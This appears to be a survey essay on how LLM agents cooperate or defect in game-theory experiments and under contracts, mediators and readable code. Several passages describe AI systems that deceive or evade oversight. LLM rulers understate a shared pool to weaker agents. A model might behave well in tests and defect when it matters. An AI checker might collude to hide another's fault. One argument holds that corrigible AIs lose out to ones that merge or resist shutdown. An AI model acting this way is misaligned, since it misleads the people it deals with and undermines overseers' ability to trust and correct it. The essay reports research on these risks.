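By 2026, reasoning was a weaker predictor of how a model would play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, against each other and against pre-programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent of rounds for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent of rounds with its reasoning mode off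 and 26.5 percent with it on.

Cooperation also changed between generations, in opposite directions at different companies. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent in Gemini 3. Users therefore can't assume that a model's successor will treat other agents the same way. Size may matter too, because GPT-5.4, which is larger than the Mini models, cooperated 48 percent of the time, and Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated much less than its larger ones.

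Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so a player who cares only about points should defect in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth. A selfish player who wanted to keep a partner cooperating as long as possible would do the same. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. This looks like a cooperative bias, though Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

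Other recent work also points to a bias in many models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports this bias in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini.

### How much depends on the prompt

The same model can cooperate often in one study and rarely in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but in at most 18.5 percent of games in any round of Affonso's tests, including the first. The payoffs made defection about equally tempting in both studies, since the grim trigger threshold is 1/2 in each. But Li and Shirado's prompt described cooperating as giving points to a partner, while Affonso's offered "Option J" and "Option F" with a list of payoffs. The wording may explain much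 of the gap, although the number of rounds also differed. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but gave an average of 14 out of 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game.

Instructions about goals also affect cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, recent models defected in nearly every one-round dilemma, whether or not they reasoned at length. Even GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 95 percent in Li and Shirado's version with equivalent payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason in writing first, which by itself lowers its cooperation, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

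A player told to maximise its own points has been told to ignore everyone else's, so if it defects in a single round, it is following instructions. The result measures skill and obedience more than inclination. The reverse can happen too. In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running on Google's Gemini bid for shares of a resource. In one version, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2 and paid whatever they bid. Equal bids gave each agent half the resource, so each gained 0.5 if both bid 0.5, and 0.9 if both bid 0.1.

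In Yao and colleagues' experiment, agents told to think only of the current round settled on the higher bids, which are the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the results depended on where they started. They approached the best joint outcome when the prompt advised them to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish anyone who exploited them. The agents could carry out a cooperative strategy, but the prompt had recommended it. In a real auction, the bidders' gains would have come at the seller's expense.

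Models may also recognise a famous game and repeat what they have read about it. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason the models they tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma. When Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, GPT-4 stayed just as unforgiving. So GPT-4 was not reacting to particular labels, but it could still have recognised the game from its payoffs.

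A more basic problem is that a model loses nothing when it loses points. Economists pay participants real money because people may be generous with imaginary sums, but LLM experiments have no equivalent. So a cooperative choice in these games shows how a model responds to a certain kind of text, not what it would sacrifice. That response can still matter to a user, because an agent that gives points away in a test might give the user's money away in a negotiation. Users usually give their agents a goal, so tests that do the same may be a better guide to how an agent would negotiate for them.

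### Contributing when nobody gains

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cooperation from habit. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which they chose because a company might use such models to run many agents at once.

Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everything they have left with probability p. Contributions are not refunded in either case.

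If each player gives an equal share of 20 units, each keeps 20. If one of them gives nothing instead, the pool falls short and that player can expect 40(1 − p). Sharing equally is therefore an equilibrium when

20 ≥ 40(1 − p), or **p ≥ 1/2**.

Below that risk, the group does best if nobody contributes. At a risk of 10 percent, for instance, players who give nothing keep 36 units on average, while players who share equally keep 20.

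Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, which neither a selfish nor a generous player would do, since the contributions helped nobody. In this they resemble the people who contributed in public goods games even when playing with computers. Much of the models' apparent cooperation may have been a tendency to divide any target equally, especially as the prompt contained a hint to do so.

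The original prompt also called the pool a "climate account" and the game a social dilemma. Neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk, but adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" did for most models. With that line added, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk, as a player who understood the game would. When the researchers asked separately which strategy paid more, several models answered correctly for each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed.

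The models adjusted just as little to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five programmed players. In some games, enough of these players never contributed that the target was out of reach, while in others they gave so much that the model's help was unnecessary. No model consistently chose the response with the highest payoff, and two kept contributing after their choices could no longer affect the result.

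A fixed habit of sharing equally works well among copies of the same model, but it leaves no margin for error. If five agents give 2 units in every round and the sixth stops in the last round, the pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target, and everyone's savings are at risk. In games between different models, a single agent that held back at the end often caused this kind of failure.

### Sharing a fishery

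People who fish the same lake face a similar problem over time. Each gains by taking more, but if they take too much between them, the fish can't recover. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues simulated this problem with fish and other shared resources in a program called GovSim, where LLM agents could talk to each other. No model sustained its resources in more than 54 percent of runs, and smaller models usually exhausted them quickly.

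Later models do better in a similar simulation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of 120 units for up to twelve rounds. Each can take up to 30 units a round, and whatever is left then doubles, up to 120, so the pool recovers fully if they take no more than 15 each. When all four had equal power, agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in all five runs. Agents running on o4-mini did so in two of the five.

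Agents need foresight more than generosity to sustain the pool. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If all four take 15 units, each earns 20. An agent that takes 30 instead earns 21.25, but the pool then recovers only to 90, and each agent earns 12.5 in the next round if all go back to taking 15. Taking 30 therefore gains the agent 1.25 in one round and loses it 7.5 in the next, so a selfish agent that looked one round ahead would hold back until near the end.

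Taking less than 15 units is closer to cooperation in the sense used here. An agent that takes 12 loses 0.25, while each of the others gains 0.75. By Borah's figures, agents running on GPT-4o took an average of about 12 units a round, and those running on GPT-5 and o3 averaged at least 15. The agents running on the newer models managed the pool safely but left less for each other.

### Where a bias could come from

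LLMs' inclinations to cooperate or defect may come from the text they are trained on. It contains much praise for people who share and keep their word, but also many textbooks in which the right answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Li and Shirado suggest that models cooperate readily because developers then train them to give answers that people like. This would explain why models from one company often resemble each other more than models of similar ability from different companies. The explanation is hard to confirm because the companies publish few details of their training.

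Li and Shirado trace the selfishness of reasoning models to the history of reasoning methods, some of which researchers developed to beat people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler possible explanation is that developers train reasoning models mainly on problems with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and if the models treat a social dilemma the same way, they will look for the move that scores best. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even direct-answer models on text written by reasoning models, which could explain why both kinds defected in the team's tests.

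Training agents to win against each other can also make them selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Dereck Piche and colleagues trained LLM agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats a task and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Agents that started out fairly cooperative learned to exploit others when each was rewarded for its own score.

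### Training agents to cooperate

If rewards can make agents selfish, different rewards might make them cooperate. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small LLM on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one of two moral rewards. One penalised it for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and the other rewarded it for the pair's combined payoff. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this through moral training, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

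An agent trained this way may be easy to exploit. With the payoffs from the first section, cooperating with a constant defector gives the pair a total of 3 points, while defecting gives them 2. An agent trained to maximize the combined payoff will therefore keep cooperating while the defector exploits it in every round. The earlier experiments with simpler agents showed that penalizing an agent for betraying a cooperator also leaves it open to exploitation by defectors.

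To address exploitation, Piche and colleagues used a training method that accounts for how an agent's choices affect what other agents learn, so the agent can benefit from teaching its partners to cooperate. These agents achieved higher joint payoffs than agents trained only on their own scores, and they resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. However, the games were fairly simple, and a deployed agent would meet opponents its developers had not anticipated.

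Even if the training works, Tewolde and colleagues point out that it depends on well-meaning developers and users choosing to use it. A user who wants to win a negotiation may prefer an agent without such training, and if selfish agents earn more, others may copy them.

Whether selfish agents earn more depends partly on whom they are compared with. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the player who contributes least always does best within its own group, unless group failure makes catastrophe certain. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, and one player gives 18 units while the other five give 20. The pool falls short, so the player who gave 18 can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2. But in a group where all six give 20, each keeps 20.

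Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from their games to simulate agents that tend to copy whichever model earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, more agents came to copy the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. When 30 agents mixed at random in many groups, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

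## Can contracts, mediators or readable code replace good will?

Whether selfish agents do well depends partly on the rules they interact under, and the people who deploy agents can choose some of those rules. For example, they could let agents sign binding contracts, or let each agent read the code that will decide the other's move. These arrangements don't require agents to share moral values or be inclined to cooperate.

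### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde and colleagues compared four such arrangements: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but saw each new partner's recent record. Mediators and contracts can work in a single round.

A mediator is a third party that players can ask to move for them, following a plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by moving for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, as A would have done anyway. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

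A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. If both defect, their payments cancel out and each gets 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for everybody than an equilibrium of the original game, then repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each make that outcome possible in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. But constant defection remains an equilibrium, as in the ordinary repeated game, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate to a mediator or sign a contract. Only an experiment can show whether LLMs reach the better equilibrium.

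### How well the arrangements worked

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) on the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and two other dilemmas.

In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. A first player who expects this won't invest, and both get 4. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, whoever named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Each gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, so selfish players end up at $2, though both could have had $5.

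The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and ran each combination of players three times. The table shows average scores across the four games, where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates fully.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
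| Reputation, with records of the partner's partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows a simulation of what might happen if users kept switching to better-scoring models. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and in each of 1,000 steps, those that score above average against the current mix gain a larger share. With no arrangement, this process drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the process favoured models that cooperated with each other.

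These results suggest that the right rules can replace a cooperative bias. Another LLM classified the models' stated reasons for their choices and found that most decisions rested at least partly on the model's own payoff. However, the simulation only changed how common each of six existing models was. It did not include models built to exploit the rules, so it does not show that the arrangements would survive them.

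A high total payoff can also be divided unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude is sometimes too nice in these games.

### Why reputation did badly

When reputation was the mechanism, all models except the two Gemini configurations defected in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Their next partners could see these defections, and models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected.

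Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so an agent had little to gain by building a good reputation. In their reasoning, models often mentioned that they were unsure what the other players intended, but they did not often mention returning a favour.

Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered the average score when it should have raised it, perhaps because LLMs handle long histories poorly. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the chance of another round was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models don't seem to have responded to the incentives that make reputation work.

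### Agents that write their own contracts

Somebody has to design the mediator or the contract, and Tewolde and colleagues gave this job to the agents. Each agent proposed a design, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The players could then accept or reject the winner. The group usually needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with success rates between 50 and 67 percent for every model except Claude, which reached 83 percent.

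In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied contracts in a longer game. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and must give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over.

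Six LLMs each played a game against a copy of themselves. Players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but could break these promises. On average, they failed to make 32 percent of promised payments when they came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a binding contract about particular squares. One version turned their agreement into a list that a program carried out. Another left it in ordinary language, and a separate LLM reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

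On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a contract in code and only 46 percent with one in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares and usually left the players needing more trades, but players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals. When they rejected a deal, they nearly always gave the existing contract as the reason, so they seem to have relied on it for help it did not provide.

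On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Contracts written in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent, while the stronger player's score did not change significantly. A stronger agent that noticed this might not sign. When players negotiated over points instead of squares, the contracts were often very one-sided. The results come mostly from one game per board for each model. Every model also played only against itself, so contracts between different companies' agents might have different results.

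### Who makes the agents pay?

In both experiments, software collected the payments, and the players could not refuse to pay. Outside a game, someone has to find out what the agents did, decide whether they broke the contract and enforce a penalty.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose that agents write the rules for a joint project as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a public record that no single participant controls. Each agent would put down a deposit and have a human owner who answers for its conduct. If the contract can seize a deposit worth more than an agent could gain by cheating, the others don't need to trust that agent.

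This works best for breaches that software can detect. A program can check whether a payment arrived, but it can't easily tell whether a research summary is honest. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the public record would show which services perform which tasks, but not what happens inside them. They also assume that most owners are reasonable and will make their agents follow the rules, so the scheme still needs some good will from people, even if it needs none from agents.

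### Programs that read each other

Agents might not need an outside enforcer if they could read each other's code. Suppose A and B each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

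Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this arrangement is fragile because both players have to submit identical code. Two programs with the same logic could defect against each other because one contains an extra blank line.

A more robust program searches for a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used a computer proof checker to confirm results about such programs. No opponent can exploit such a program by defecting while it cooperates, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

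Two of these programs might seem to be stuck, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. Roughly, the argument goes like this:

1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so S will be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the two programs.
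4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself.
5. S therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

This sketch ignores the limit on the length of proofs, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

Programs can also simulate each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe one that cooperates outright 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program cooperates outright, which takes about a hundred layers on average. Every program above that one then copies the cooperation. A player who always defects against this program gets an average payoff of 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

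### What can a neural network prove about itself?

An LLM is much harder to verify than a short program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody knows how to prove from them that it will keep a particular agreement. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Even if B could inspect all of this, B would still need to know that the system it inspected was the one that would act.

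B might still learn something by testing A's model. But Duclaux and colleagues show that such partial information is useless if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes. The only outcomes in which neither player gains by switching programs are then the equilibria of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect.

Imperfect detection can be enough, however. Suppose B detects a planned defection with probability q and defects in response, but never mistakes a cooperator for a defector. By planning to defect, A gets 3 if B misses it and 1 if B detects it. Cooperating is at least as good when

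2 ≥ 3(1 − q) + q, or **q ≥ 1/2**.

Tests can achieve this only if A's model can't tell them apart from the real situation. If it can, it may cooperate in every test and defect when the outcome matters.

In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. The researchers consider this a risk as well as a benefit. An AI system used to check another might cooperate with it to hide a fault.

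An LLM agent could avoid some of these difficulties by writing a short program to make the decision for it. The other side would then have to understand only the program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether LLMs can understand such programs. Models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and revealing strategy names removed, and 84 percent of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

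Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested agents that ran on the LLM Kimi K2 and wrote programs to play against each other. Before each match, the agents could study the opponent's previous program and revise their own. Some had instructions to deceive when it helped, for example by writing misleading code, but they did not score much better than their opponents. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since all the agents ran on one model and a stronger model might write code that weaker ones misread.

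Reading code has failed before. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs playing the prisoner's dilemma received each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The paper proposes that players instead write their strategies in ordinary prose for an LLM to interpret. Prose can cover situations that are hard to express in code, but the LLM may misinterpret a strategy, and both players would have to accept the LLM's interpretation.

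### Sharing secrets on conditions

Even parties that can make binding promises may fail to agree because one knows something the other doesn't. In Fearon's theory of war, for example, a state may be unable to convince its rival that it is strong. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a similar case to show why simply revealing the truth may not help.

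Suppose again that A and B dispute something worth 100 and that war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. B has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. A thinks there is a one in five chance that B is strong.

If A offers 60, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A's expected payoff is 20. B has an 80% chance of being weak, so the low offer gives A an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. A therefore makes the low offer, and the two go to war whenever B is strong.

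If B is strong, it could invite inspectors, and A might then offer 70, which would leave both sides 10 better off than a war. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in B's defences. If A attacked it, B would lose 30 and end up with only 40, so B keeps the inspectors out.

Conditional disclosure would solve this problem. B would use a program that reveals its secrets only if A's program is committed to offering 70 and leaving the weak point alone. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem in which parties that can make these conditional commitments, and can prove that what they reveal is true, can reach outcomes that waste nothing, even in a single round. Conditional disclosure is especially useful for AI agents if they can show parts of their code or data more easily than people can show their thoughts. But the theorem assumes that nobody can present false information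 as true, and Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities.

### Merging goals

Agents with opposed goals might also remove the conflict by merging. In the mailing list post *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs could build a third whose goal was a weighted average of theirs, then transfer all their resources to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

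For example, suppose A wants to build telescopes and B wants to plant forests, and together they have 100 units of resources. If they fought, A would end up with 60 and B with 20, and the fight would destroy the other 20. They agree to share what they save by not fighting, which entitles A to 70 and B to 30. Suppose also that each values spending on its goal by the logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. They can then give the new AI the goal of choosing x, the amount it spends on telescopes, to maximise

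0.7 ln(x) + 0.3 ln(100 − x).

The best choice is x = 70, because moving one unit in either direction would lose more than it gained. The weights match the bargain, so they depend on power. If A would keep 75 after a fight and B only 5, A's weight would be 0.85 and B's 0.15. If B could keep nothing and cause no damage, its weight would be zero.

The form of the goals matters too. If each unit were worth as much as the last, the new AI would spend all 100 units on telescopes whenever A's weight was above one half. A and B would then have to specify a fixed split.

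Merging could also prevent the commitment problem that arises when power shifts, because once both sides have handed over their resources, neither can grow stronger and demand better terms. Dai thought AIs might therefore keep merging until only one was left. AIs that could not merge might instead rewrite their goals to match each other's, with a trusted third party checking that they had all done so. But if this left only two large groups, there would be no third party to check them.

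In the later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on such laws to protect them too. Dai also suggested that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could find it hard to merge with one that doesn't, and might then lose out to AIs that merge more easily.

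Current LLMs don't have explicit goals that anyone could combine this way, and even the values they express change with the prompt. Future systems may have more definite goals, but if they are also neural networks, checking the new AI could be as hard as checking the old ones.

The parties also have reasons to lie before they merge. In the example, if B convinced A that a fight would leave each of them with 40, they would agree on equal weights, and B's share would rise from 30 to 50. A might ask to see B's code and resources, but B could hide some of them or show A a false copy. An agent that works for somebody usually controls that person's money, not its own, so it would need its owner's permission to hand anything over.

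## What happens when some AI agents have more power than others?

Most of the experiments so far gave every AI agent the same options. Outside the lab, a company may let one agent control a budget that several others depend on, or one customer's agent may run on a better model than another's.

### A pool with a ruler

Borah tested unequal power in the shared-pool simulation where most models had cooperated well as equals. As before, whatever the four agents leave in the pool doubles after each of up to twelve rounds, to a maximum of 120 units. If they leave fewer than 12, the pool collapses and the game ends. The simulation has four versions:

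- **Equals.** All four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to 30 units.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took, then also takes up to 30.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, each taking up to 30. The king can then take everything they left.
- **Misreporting king.** Before the peasants choose, the king tells them how large the pool is, truthfully or not. They can't check.

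The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
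| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For the six models in Borah's main comparison, from GPT-4o to o4-mini, the survival rate fell by an average of 53 percent under a boss, 77 percent under a king and 87 percent under a misreporting king. For the five other models, it fell by an average of only 12 percent under a boss, but the two kinds of king reduced it about as much as they did for the first six.

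Human groups also did worse under a king in the experiment that inspired the simulation, but they played only once, so the two effect sizes can't be compared.

### Kings who hurt themselves

In the simulation, even a selfish king should avoid emptying the pool. Suppose the peasants take 15 units each, leaving 75. A king who takes all 75 earns a third of them, or 25, and ends the game. A king who takes 15 earns 5 plus a quarter of the remaining 60, for a total of 20, and the pool recovers to 120. If he did this for eleven rounds and took everything in the twelfth, he would earn 245. Olson's stationary bandit would limit what he takes from his subjects for the same reason.

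GPT-4o's king came close to this strategy. It took roughly 15 to 20 units a round until the eleventh round, then about 75 in the last, reasoning that it no longer needed to preserve the pool. GPT-4o-mini's king took almost 73 units on average in the first round, and the pool collapsed immediately.

Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain the destructive kings' behavior. In a separate test, Borah asked the six main models to choose between taking the maximum immediately and taking a sustainable amount over several rounds. Each model chose correctly at least 92 percent of the time. The prompts may have contributed to the collapses, because they spelled out the payoff for the current round, set no overall goal, and included a reminder that the king could take everything.

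Limiting the ruler to 30 units helped a great deal. Across the six main models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. With four of these models, the average agent in the boss version earned more than all four agents together in the king version. A selfish ruler who foresaw this would have good reason to accept a limit on its power.

### What the weaker agents expect

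A boss's power can also change how the workers behave. With GPT-5, the boss took about 30 units each round and each worker took about 9, for a total of 57, which let the pool keep recovering. Under the payoff rule, the boss earned about 26 a round and each worker about 19. This is one of the unequal but stable arrangements that the folk theorem allows.

GPT-5's king took about 26 units in the first round, slightly less than the boss did. But the peasants took more than their equal share of a sustainable harvest in 64 percent of their choices, compared with 8 percent for the workers. In their written reasoning, the peasants often concluded that holding back was pointless if the king could take whatever they left. The king's ability to take everything seems to have undermined cooperation even when the king did not fully use it.

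Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely decides what happens to the pool. Across the eleven models, pools collapsed sooner when rulers took a larger share of what was left, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation is built into the game, since a king who takes everything ends the game. Weaker agents can also help cause a collapse, as the GPT-5 peasants did. So did the o4-mini peasants, who took more than their sustainable share in every choice.

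In the six main models, kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. All but GPT-4o-mini's tended to understate it, which encourages peasants to take less and leave more for the king. However, the prompt told kings that the figure did not have to be true and warned peasants that it might be false, so the result is better evidence that models will deceive when permitted than that they will break a rule against lying.

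For these six models, letting the king misreport did not significantly reduce how long the pool lasted, but it did increase the king's share. But in Borah's separate test of Gemini-3.1-Flash, the pool survived every run under an ordinary king and none under a misreporting king.

### What the simulation isolates

All the agents in a run use the same model, so they start with much the same values and inclination to cooperate. They also have the same payoff formula. The versions differ in who moves last, how much the ruler can take and what the others know. If a pool lasts among equals and collapses under a ruler, differences in the agents' values cannot explain it.

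A model might still behave badly as a king because its training data describes greedy kings. To check this, Borah reran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names in place of "king" and "peasant". The results hardly changed. GPT-4o still kept the pool from running out in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still exhausted it almost immediately.

The runs with GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash under an ordinary king show that agents in this setting can cooperate without comparable power, although comparable power clearly helps. A ruler with enough restraint or foresight can make up for its absence. But the peasants had no way to guarantee this restraint, and the same rulers often failed once they could misreport.

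Five runs per version is a small number, especially because Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible. Llama-3.3-70B's king exhausted the pool after two rounds every time, so we learn little more from its five runs than from one. The agents also knew which round was last, which gave them a reason to take more at the end.

More importantly, the peasants in the simulation could not talk, punish the king or leave. Boehm's foragers did all three to men who tried to dominate them. The peasants could only take more before the king moved, which hurt everyone. The simulation therefore shows how fragile cooperation is when the weak have almost no other way to respond. A group with more effective ways to resist might do much better.

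### Equal shares and unequal values

Agents can also have unequal power because one gains less from cooperating. Yao and colleagues studied this with two Gemini agents that each chose how much of a good to buy. The price per unit was the total amount the two bought, so when one bought more, the other paid a higher price. If both valued a unit at 15, selfish agents would each buy 5 units and gain 25. They would each gain about 28 if they bought only 3.75. In one game, two agents moved from the selfish amounts to the better ones within five rounds.

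Yao and colleagues then made one agent value the good more than the other. When the gap was small, the two still bought equal amounts. When it was large, each abruptly switched to whatever was best for itself. The paper describes the switch only in words and doesn't give the size of the gap at which it happened.

The agents did not know each other's valuations and usually assumed they were the same as their own. Their reasoning suggests they were willing to match each other's purchases until it cost them too much. Yao and colleagues based this explanation partly on the agents' own accounts, so it still needs testing on new games.

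An agreement to buy equal amounts might stop working when one agent values a unit more than the other does. Suppose one agent values a unit at 15 and the other at 12. If both play selfishly, they buy 6 and 3 units and gain 36 and 9. With equal purchases, the first agent can gain at most about 28, so it does better without the agreement. Equal purchases can benefit the first agent only if the second values a unit at about 14.1 or more.

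The two could still cooperate on unequal terms. If they bought 5.2 and 2.2 units, they would gain about 39.5 and 10.1, more than either would gain by playing selfishly. The agents in the experiment apparently had a rule for sharing equally but did not find a bargain that suited unequal parties. Hauser and colleagues' condition similarly implies that when full cooperation fails, unequal players can sometimes sustain a smaller or differently divided bargain.

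### Fairness rules that assume equality

A fairness rule can do harm if it treats every difference in earnings as a sign of unfair behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested such rules on simple agents that learn by trial and error. In one environment, ten agents gather apples, which grow back only if enough are left nearby. An agent can also zap another out of the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 for each apple and the other five earned 1.5.

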